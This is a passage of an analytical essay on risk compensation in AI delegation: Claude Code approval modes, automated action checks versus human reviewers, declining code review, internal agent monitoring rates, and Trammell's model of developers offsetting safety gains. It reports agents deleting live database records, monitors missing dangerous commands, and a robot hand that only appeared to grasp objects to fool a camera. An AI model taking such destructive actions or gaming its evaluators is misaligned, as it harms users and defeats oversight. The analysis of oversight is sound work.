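In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user to approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user can loosen this by letting the agent edit files freely while still asking about most commands, by writing a rule that allows certain commands, or by turning off nearly all the prompts, which Anthropic recommends only on isolated machines. In March 2026, manual approval was still the default. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that manual approval limited unattended work and that some developers had disabled it.

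Auto-approve removes users' chance to stop an action before it happens. They can still watch the agent and interrupt it, or inspect the code afterwards. That is enough if the agent has damaged a file they can restore, but too late if it has emailed a customer.

Hedlund's conditions suggest that users of coding agents will compensate. The approval prompts are hard to miss, turning them off saves time, and most users are free to do so. But users might turn them off because they are tired of clicking, even if the agent has become no safer. More use of auto-approve is therefore weak evidence of risk compensation unless users were responding to a better agent.

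### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its agents. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Anthropic measured the length of each turn, from the user's instruction until the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, so the increase reflects a small number of very long turns.

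The comparison of new and experienced users is partly a comparison of different people. It covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted auto-approve from the start. New accounts also began in manual mode, so users who changed the setting could only move towards less manual approval.

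It is also unclear whether users were responding to a safer agent. The longest runs grew longer smoothly, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that existing models could already handle more independence than people gave them. If so, some users were correcting their own excessive caution about an unchanged system, which is not risk compensation. But people may take months to discover what a better model can do, as drivers did with antilock brakes, and such a slow response would also produce smooth growth.

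From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times staff intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The figures don't show whether staff became less watchful or the agent made fewer mistakes that needed correcting.

### Less checking or different checking

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving every step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong.

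A user who rejects an approval prompt also stops the agent, so more interruptions do not necessarily mean more supervision. Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that each instruction led to about ten actions on average. If five of the ten need approval and a user rejects 3% of the prompts, he stops the agent 15 times in 100 turns, more often than the experienced users interrupted it. A fair comparison would count rejections and interruptions together.

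Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In the autonomy study, users supplied missing technical information or corrections in about a third of interruptions. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed.

Users scrutinize some decisions more closely than others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out a particular action. In the expertise study, which covered about 400,000 sessions, people similarly made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

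This is good evidence that people check differently, and doing so may be a sensible use of their time, since a bad plan can waste hours and most commands are routine. But a careful reading of the plan will not catch a dangerous command that the agent chooses later. For example, an agent with permission to tidy up old files could delete the wrong folder even though the plan was fine.

How much this matters depends on how often agents take irreversible actions. Anthropic's autonomy study examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It classed only 0.8% as irreversible and most as low-risk. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. These estimates are generous because the AI model that classified the actions tended to report human involvement where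 there was none.

A rate of 0.8% is one action in 125. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each, so if the same rate applied there, roughly one session in three would include an irreversible action. Most of these actions would be harmless, such as sending an email that the user wanted to send.

People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks.

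The agents' work has also become more consequential. In the expertise study, the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, and the share of sessions spent deploying, configuring or running software grew from 14% to 21%. Anthropic based its value estimates on what a freelancer would charge, so they are only a rough guide to how much people would lose if a task went wrong. Still, a mistake in software that customers are using usually does more harm than a mistake in a draft.

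### An automated check replaces the prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which an automated check, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. The check allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks the rest. On 22 October Anthropic said it would make auto mode the default in most of its other apps the following week.

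Anthropic's main argument was that people had stopped reading the approval prompts. Users approved 97% of them, whereas Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported 93% five months earlier. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97% of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97%. The increase could mean that users had grown more complacent or that the agent was making better requests.

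By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version had already written rules that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off.

To find out how well people review the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The table gives the results when the automated check judged the same commands.

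| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Keeping human approval alongside the check would have added almost nothing. The check and the testers together caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those the check missed, where a second opinion would have been most useful.

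Testers also became less alert, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like automation complacency and resembles the experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. It is not clear evidence of risk compensation, because the agent did not become more reliable during the session.

Real users may catch more dangerous commands than the testers did, because the testers had no projects of their own to lose and so had less reason to be careful. The experiment also didn't measure how often the check and the testers stopped safe commands. A full comparison would include this, since a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the check.

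### How much extra work would use up the gain

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. The agent caused serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

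The rate with the check is lower by a factor of about 2.6 (6.3 ÷ 2.4). But auto mode also lets the agent work unattended for longer, which Anthropic presents as one of its main benefits. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave the most capable models running for hours on large tasks. Nuro, a self-driving company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have results ready for review by morning.

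By the same arithmetic as in the refund example, the entire gain disappears once the amount of work multiplied by the loss per failure has grown by a factor of 2.625. The table uses 100 as the expected loss under manual approval.

| Amount of unattended work | Cost of a failure | Expected loss | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 38 | 0% |
| 1.25 times | Unchanged | 48 | 15% |
| 1.25 times | 1.27 times | 60 | 36% |
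| 1.62 times | 1.62 times | 100 | 100% |
| 2.625 times | Unchanged | 100 | 100% |
| 4 times | Unchanged | 152 | 185% |

The second row uses Anthropic's report that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests. (A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review and merging.) The third row adds the 27% rise in the value of the average task, assuming that the harm from a failure rose by the same proportion. On those figures, most of the gain would remain. But a developer who used to run an agent for three hours a day, and now also leaves it running for five hours at night, runs it for 2.7 times as long.

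The table is an illustration rather than an estimate, mainly because it relies on flagged sessions. Suppose there are 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 automatic ones. If the safety system flags 100 of each, about 6 manual sessions and 2 automatic ones involve serious harm. If it flags 300 automatic sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more that can trigger a flag, about 7 involve serious harm and the automatic mode's advantage disappears. If it flags only 50, about 1 involves serious harm and the advantage doubles. The ratio for all sessions could therefore be well above or below 2.6.

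The two groups of sessions may also have differed in other ways. Auto mode was optional in May and June, so cautious users, or users with safer projects, may have been more likely to choose it. Help Net Security reported that auto mode worked only with Anthropic's newer models when it launched in March. If that was still partly true in May and June, some of the difference in harm may come from better models rather than from the check. If automatic sessions were already longer, the 2.4% includes some of the extra work, which the table would then count twice.

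Manual approval is also the wrong baseline for developers who had turned off the prompts. Auto mode gives them a check they didn't have, and they may not leave the agent alone any longer than before, so the offset could be close to zero. It is likely to be larger for developers who used to approve every step and now start a long task before going home.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells the agent and benefits when customers give the agent more work. It also designed the comparisons and published the figures itself. The figures could still be right, and the gap in the tester study is too large for small choices of method to explain. But outsiders cannot recalculate the results for flagged sessions, whereas they can do so with much of Waymo's crash data. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If they follow that advice,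 the harm from a failure in unattended work will grow more slowly.

### Reviewing the finished code

A company that stops approving an agent's actions can still review the agent's code before using it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

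Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of the increase. The study's main estimate of AI's effect, which compares developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

The obvious signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. He and colleagues call the merge rate "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature.

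Human review declined much more:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's developers also produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The number that received a written human comment therefore rose by about two-thirds (3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 = 1.67), even though their share fell. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 ÷ 11 = 9.0).

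Reviewers' workload could explain this without risk compensation. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review, and people with too much to read will skim even if they trust the author no more than before. Reviewers also took about 20% longer over AI-written pull requests than over others of similar size by the same developer, which does not suggest blind trust. But the company chose to send more code through automated review and approval. A manager who makes that choice because the results still look good is compensating, like the manager in the refund example who drops the review.

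The steady revert rate rules out a sudden collapse in quality, but it does not show that less review was harmless. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code would be to maintain. Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a fault, which takes longer when fewer people read the code. And because the company was making many more changes, the same revert rate meant that it was undoing many more of them than before.

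Open-source projects show a similar strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined pull requests from 224 organizations that develop AI. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 64% fewer comments per line on code with signs of AI use than reviewers had written per line in early 2024, before coding agents were common. On code without such signs, they wrote 54% fewer.

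Comments per line fell in both groups, which suggests a shortage of reviewers' time more than special trust in AI, although some of the second group's code may also have come from AI. The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024, so if comments per line fell by about half or a little more, reviewers were writing about as many comments in total as before, or slightly more.

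Reviewers were about 8 percentage points less likely to look at AI-written pull requests at all, but the gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it. Among accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of pull requests a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In projects that were active throughout, it fell to about 40%.

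Other studies of open-source projects disagree about how closely people read code from AI. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that pull requests from people with little stake in a project received less scrutiny than those from its core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's, but that the work of four of the five agents drew more comments. More comments may mean closer attention or more problems to discuss. They may also come from automated reviewers, which wrote about half of all comments at the company He and colleagues studied.

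## Companies and the decisions they hand to AI

A company that uses AI agents decides what work to give them and how closely people check it. It can give them more tasks of the same kind or use them in more departments, which increases the breadth of delegation. It can also increase the weight by letting them make decisions where mistakes have worse consequences. In the refund example, the company adds breadth by handing over more refunds and weight by handing over larger ones.

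Giving AI a wider range of decisions, or more consequential ones, can offset a gain in reliability. More consequential decisions also make the worst single failure more damaging, just as new building behind a levee makes the worst flood more damaging. Most available figures measure the range of decisions, so they provide little evidence about whether companies have raised the stakes as AI has improved.

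### The spread of AI agents

In May and June 2026 the consulting firm McKinsey asked 1,719 people about their organizations' use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). "Scaling" here means that an organization has gone beyond experiments and pilots.

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling AI agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 27% | 40% |
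| Scaling AI agents, smaller organizations | 21% | 22% |
| Using AI in three or more business functions | 51% | 56% |

Most of the increase at large organizations came from those already trying agents out. The share experimenting or running pilots fell from 43% to 33%, while the share using no agents fell only from 30% to 27%.

An organization counts as scaling agents if it does so in at least one business function, but few do so in any given function. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These figures don't show what the agents decide. The survey would count an IT agent that resets passwords the same way as one that manages the company's only backups. Many respondents were senior executives, who may not know how closely their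 staff check the results.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software, was automation. On Claude.ai, its chat service, the share was about 50%. Automation here means giving Claude a task to complete instead of working on it together, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) notes that it often included delegating the whole task. The 77% figure doesn't measure how often people review the results or how important the tasks are, since a company can automate a task and still have someone read every result, and it can also automate trivial tasks.

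### The research that Claude leads

Anthropic has a more detailed measure of how much it delegates to AI. Its R&D Automation Index rates tasks in the company's AI research and development on a scale devised by the research organization Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the scale as running from level 0, where AI has no part in the task, to level 5, where it works without any human involvement. At level 3, AI does large pieces of work under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

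Claude led less than 1% of this work in February 2026 and 26% in August. (Soni's 2026 Reuters article, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March.) By August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

AI models had improved quickly before this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. The increase in delegation could therefore be risk compensation, but much of it may be work that earlier models could not do at all. To tell, we would need to know whether Anthropic accepted more risk because Claude had become more reliable, and the index does not measure risk.

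A task that moves from level 3 to level 4 gets looser supervision, which is one way to compensate. The stakes don't necessarily rise, because Claude could be leading a routine software test or the design of an expensive training run. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic expects its monitoring to change as agents take on longer and more consequential tasks. The index does not measure how consequential the tasks are. Anthropic also acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method for such measurements.

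Software does most of the checking. About 30,000 agents work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, and an automated monitor screens every action before it happens. In August the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. About 50 of those go to human reviewers. BusinessToday says the second system flags one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million. These reviewers therefore see about one in every one to two million.

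The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous or that the monitor misses a lot. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. If Anthropic's internal monitor missed the same share, and every block was justified, about 2,600 dangerous actions would have gone through in August. The true number could be much lower if many blocks were false alarms.

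Staff also supervise the agents they start. According to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, which suggests that people still make many of the decisions, though not necessarily with care. Slow replies can also raise this figure, since an agent left waiting overnight for an answer will have spent most of its session idle. The share of interactive sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, so supervision has become a larger part of the job.

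METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic from inside between August and October 2026. It found that researchers there used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. That fits the index, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work. But Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

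Companies can now gain a lot by dropping a check, because human attention is scarce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review now limits Anthropic's output. When people wrote the code, skipping a review saved an hour of a colleague's time, but now it may also release finished work from several agents that is waiting for approval. In Hedlund's terms, the company's reason to compensate grows as the AI gets faster, even if the code is no more reliable.

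### When the work gets heavier

There are few direct measures of how much is at stake in the decisions companies hand to AI. Even the estimated value of Claude Code sessions, which has risen, reflects what the work would cost to buy rather than how much harm a mistake would do.

AI systems can also fail more often on larger tasks. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. The refund example assumed that the new system got 0.2% of refunds wrong whatever their size. Suppose instead it gets 0.5% of the larger, more complicated ones wrong, and each mistake costs $2,500. The expected loss is then $12.50 per refund, more than the $10 under the old system, and the offset is 131%. A manager who relied on the error rate for the old refunds would have expected an offset of only 37.5%.

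Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was enough evidence that it was safe in the 737 MAX-8 airliner, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026). But the tanker had operated in easier conditions, and the airliner's version of the subsystem differed in important ways, which Boeing did not explain to pilots. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

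The title *Unsafe at any AUC* adapts that of Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model predicts. Kroll and colleagues draw on Nader's point that carmakers blamed reckless drivers for crashes when the makers were also responsible. They argue that AI companies make a similar mistake when they treat a model's test score as proof that the whole system is safe, including the people and procedures around it. They mention seat belts only in passing, as something that would have helped, and do not discuss whether belts made drivers bolder.

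Risk compensation can occur when companies hand decisions to AI, because companies respond to the safety they perceive. A manager who sees a model's score rise from 95% to 99% may give the model more consequential work, although the score doesn't measure whether anyone would notice a mistake or be able to reverse it.

### Restraint and retreat

Many organizations have delegated little to AI. In McKinsey's survey, 41% of respondents from smaller organizations reported using no agents, compared with 42% a year earlier. One in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. That limit comes from cost rather than risk, and would probably ease if AI became cheaper. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. Companies may have delegated less than planned or given the staff other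 work.

The heaviest users seem to take more precautions. Tinkoff and colleagues looked separately at the 6% of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profits and significant value to AI. This group was more than three times as likely as others to report scaling agents in most business functions, and much more likely to report efforts to prevent unauthorized or unintended actions. More controls alongside more delegation should reduce the offset. But the group has only 92 people, and a company with more agents needs more controls just to keep the risk constant.

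Some companies add human review for reasons other than safety. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* summarizes interviews that Anthropic conducted with 58 customers and published in November 2026. At one law firm, junior lawyers were learning less because AI had begun writing the first drafts of some documents. To train its staff, the firm began having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together, which should also catch mistakes.

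General Motors retreated much further with Cruise, its driverless-taxi company. Lehner and Yeo (2025) recount in *When is using AI the rational choice?* that a September 2023 report found Cruise's cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents in San Francisco than human-driven ride-hail cars. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car stopped, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California withdrew Cruise's permit, General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere, and about a year later it stopped investing in driverless taxis.

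Lehner and Yeo, of the American research organization MITRE, argue that the accident outweighed Cruise's safety record because a human driver would not have made that mistake. This may not fully explain the reaction, since California's regulator also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Waymo has also grown since then, so one company's retreat did not stop the industry. Still, the number of accidents alone can't easily explain the reaction.

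### Blame for mistakes a person would not have made

Lehner and Yeo use cases like this to argue that decision makers may delegate too little. Their example is a doctor who reads scans for cancer, with or without AI. Their invented figures work out as follows for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer.

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 200 | 145 | 160 |
| False alarms among 800 healthy patients | 180 | 160 |
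| Average score for the results | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Average score including blame and credit | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The third row gives 2 points for each cancer found, -10 for each one missed, -1 for each false alarm and 1 for each correct all-clear. Counting only results, the AI more than doubles the score.

The 15 extra cancers found are the net result of 25 that the doctor finds only because of the AI and 10 that she misses because of it. A missed cancer usually prompts a review, so Lehner and Yeo assume an 80% chance that someone traces the mistake to the AI. If that happens, the hospital or the doctor loses a further 30 points through a reprimand, a lawsuit or bad publicity. A cancer found thanks to the AI earns 5 points of credit if anyone notices, but they assume only a 1% chance of that because nobody investigates a correct diagnosis. After adding blame and credit, the people who decide whether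 to use the AI are better off without it, although patients are worse off.

This result depends heavily on the numbers. If the penalty were 26 points instead of 30, or if reviewers traced 70% of such mistakes instead of 80%, the decision makers would do slightly better with the AI. The example shows that blame can stop decision makers from adopting a useful AI, but not how often this happens.

Lehner and Yeo expect decision makers to overestimate how often AI causes mistakes. Experts tend to overrate their own accuracy, and after a failure people easily believe they would have seen the problem. In a case that didn't involve AI, a court awarded over $800,000 against a radiologist who had missed a cancer. His defence was that other doctors could see it only because they already knew where it was.

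A better AI does not necessarily attract less blame. Combining a doctor with an AI helps most when they make different mistakes, but then more of the AI's mistakes are ones the doctor would have avoided. Blame could also start to encourage delegation, because once most hospitals use AI, a doctor who misses a cancer without it may have to explain why she didn't use it.

Excessive caution also complicates estimates of the offset. If half the hospitals in a region refuse a good AI, the region gets only half the benefit that engineers predicted, and Evans's formula gives an offset of 50%. But nobody has taken more risk, so none of the shortfall is risk compensation.

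### How a company differs from a driver

A driver who takes more risk can be hurt in the crash, whereas a company that hands more decisions to AI can leave much of the loss with its customers. This makes risk compensation more likely. Suppose that letting an AI decide larger refunds saves a company $3 a case in wages but adds $8 a case to the expected loss. A company that bears the whole loss should not do this. If customers bear three-quarters of it, the company loses only $2 and comes out $1 ahead, although the company and its customers together are $5 worse off. Lawsuits and lost business shift some of the loss back to the company.

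Companies sometimes take on risks they could have left with a supplier. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organizations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. If that software fails, those organizations have no supplier to hold responsible, which should make them more careful.

The managers who decide what to delegate may not bear the company's losses, which also makes risk compensation more likely. A manager who cancels a review gets credit for the savings immediately and may have left before the first expensive failure, like the officials who approve building behind a levee. Blame may also fall on someone with less control. Kroll and colleagues use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a whole system fails. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a woman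 who was pushing a bicycle. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognize her.

This weakens Lehner and Yeo's argument, which depends on blame reaching the people who choose to use the AI. If a nurse takes the blame for failing to catch a medical chatbot's bad advice, the manager who bought the chatbot has little reason to be cautious.

Competition may also push a company to delegate more to AI when its rivals cut costs that way, like the racing driver whose rivals brake later. A company that then brings back human review has to pay for it while its rivals do not. But smaller organizations barely increased their use of agents in the year when large ones moved ahead, so competition has not forced everyone to keep pace.

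Companies can also measure their errors much better than drivers can, which could either encourage or limit compensation. A driver may go decades without a serious crash, while a company that makes thousands of similar decisions can count its failures. The company is therefore more likely to notice an improvement, which is Hedlund's first condition, and to act on it, but it is also more likely to notice if it has compensated too much.

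The most expensive failures are usually the hardest to count. If one in 10,000 large decisions goes badly wrong, a company that makes 5,000 of them has a 61% chance of seeing no such failure. Managers may also reject the numbers they have. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt it. The bank changed the assumptions in its risk model and collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates rose.

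Many large technology companies decide when to take risks by measuring how often their online services fail. They give each service an "error budget", which is the amount of failure they will accept. A service that may be down 0.1% of the time, for example, has a budget of about 43 minutes a month. Developers can release new features while some of the budget remains, and they wait when it runs out. This resembles Wilde's target level of risk, except that the company sets the target openly and can check whether it has met it. The system deliberately allows risk compensation, since a more reliable service has more of its budget left for risky releases.

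Kroll and colleagues approve of error budgets mainly because managers agree to slow down before they know which release they will have to delay. Managers can usually overrule the budget, but then have to explain why in a formal review. A company could set a similar budget for the decisions it hands to AI. It would have to measure the budget in money lost rather than the number of errors, because otherwise it could hand over decisions with much more at stake without appearing to exceed the budget.

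## AI developers and the release of more capable systems

Safety research can influence how capable a system AI companies release and how widely they let people use it. For example, developers make chatbots more reliable with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. The economist Philip Trammell suggested in 2024 that this technique may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, models than they would have without it. He built a small mathematical model to work out when a developer would offset part of a safety gain and when it would offset all of it or more.

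### Trammell's model

A single developer deploys an AI system that either turns out to be safe or causes a catastrophe that wipes out humanity. The chance of survival, P, depends on two quantities. S is the amount of safety work, which people outside the company have already done. C is the capability that the developer deploys, meaning both how powerful the system is and how widely people use it. C = 0 stands for the most capable system that poses no risk. Trammell assumes that

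P = e^(-C/S)

so capability lowers the chance of survival and safety work raises it. If C is half of S, the chance of survival is 61%. If they are equal, it is 37%.

The developer values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is how much better it considers life without AI than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses C to make P(C + k) as large as possible. Adding a little capability increases C + k at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces P at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability while the gain is larger than the loss, and stops when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore

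C = S - k

or zero if S is less than k. Substituting this into the formula for survival gives

P = e^-(1 - k/S)

If k is positive, more safety work reduces the chance of survival once S exceeds k. Trammell thinks a positive k is more typical, because most people would rather live without AI than die. The table uses k = 1.

| Safety work (S) | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of survival | Chance if C had stayed as in the row above |
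|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 0.74 |

When safety (S) doubles from 2 to 4, each unit of capability (C) becomes half as dangerous. The developer responds by doubling C + k from 2 to 4. Since k is fixed at 1, C triples from 1 to 3, so capability grows faster than safety. The risk of catastrophe would have fallen from 39% to 22% if the developer had left C alone. Instead it rises to 53%, because the added capability offsets about 178% of that reduction.

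Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. When carrots get cheaper, people buy more of them, and some people buy fewer potatoes as a result. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. How much survival the developer gives up for capability depends on k. If k is 0, meaning the developer sees life without AI as no better than a catastrophe, C always equals S and the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does, an offset of 100%. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would rather risk everything than do without AI.

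The developer gains from safety work even as survival becomes less likely. With k = 1, its expected payoff, P(C + k), rises from 1 to 1.2 to 1.9 as S increases from 1 to 2 to 4. The developer uses the safety gain to get more of something it values, as a driver uses better brakes to arrive sooner.

Trammell distinguishes this response from "crowding out", in which a developer does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more. He excludes crowding out by assuming that the developer does no safety work, though a real company could respond in both ways.

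### A limit on capability

These results assume that more capability always brings the developer more benefit. But at any given time, a system above some level of capability probably costs more than it earns, even if it is perfectly safe. Suppose that this level is C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability deployed (C) | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 |
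| 10 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 |

The chance of survival now falls as S rises to 4, where the developer reaches the limit. Beyond that point, the developer has no use for more capability, so the offset is zero and the chance of survival rises. Trammell considers the sharp turn at S = 4 unrealistic and expects that, in practice, developers would always compensate a little.

He illustrates the U-shape with aviation. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements therefore increased the number of crashes by making flying worthwhile. Once planes were safe enough for mass travel, further improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little reason to offset these improvements by flying recklessly, because that would only make tickets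 slightly cheaper and save passengers a few minutes.

The aviation example uses two measures. The total number of crashes rose early on, while the later fall is in crashes per flight, which had probably been falling from the start. For AI, Trammell's argument depends only on the total, because C includes how widely people use a system and one catastrophe is enough.

The distance from the limit may explain why the offset varies so much. A racing driver can nearly always gain places by going faster, so the risk of a crash is what holds him back. Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. Heroin kills fewer people, apparently because its danger puts most people off. He suggests that if someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, it might become more popular than alcohol and kill more people. This is a guess, but it shows how an offset could exceed 100% without anyone acting irrationally.

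Trammell doesn't claim to know how large the offset is for AI. He expects most safety work in most fields to do some good, partly because people take time to respond to it and the risk is lower in the meantime.

### When a developer misjudges the risk

A developer may think its system is safer than it is. If it believes that people have done twice as much safety work as they have, it chooses C = 2S - k. With k = 1 and S = 2, it deploys 3 units of capability instead of 1, and the chance of survival is 22% instead of 61%. At S = 4, the chance falls to 17%. The error lowers the chance of survival at every level of safety work, but as before, the developer deploys more capability when more safety work has been done.

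Overrating each new improvement is worse. If the developer thinks safety has quadrupled whenever it has only doubled, it deploys 15 units of capability at S = 4, and the chance of survival is about 2%. If it instead thinks safety has only doubled when it has quadrupled, it deploys 1 unit and the chance is 78%. Trammell concludes that, other things equal, the best safety work looks less effective than it is. This is hard to arrange because a developer has to know about a technique to use it.

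*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives several reasons why developers and regulators might overrate AI safety work. An unsafe system can look safe. In one experiment, people trained a robot hand to grasp objects by judging its performance on camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Methods that work on current systems may also fail on more capable ones. Some companies may do safety research mainly to appear responsible.

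To prevent a false sense of security, Guest and colleagues recommend that outside auditors assess risky systems and that researchers state whether they expect a technique to work on more capable models. They also want developers to be able to restrict or withdraw a system after release, for instance by running it on their own servers. That would limit the harm from a misjudgement even if nobody noticed it before release.

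### Whether developers are holding back

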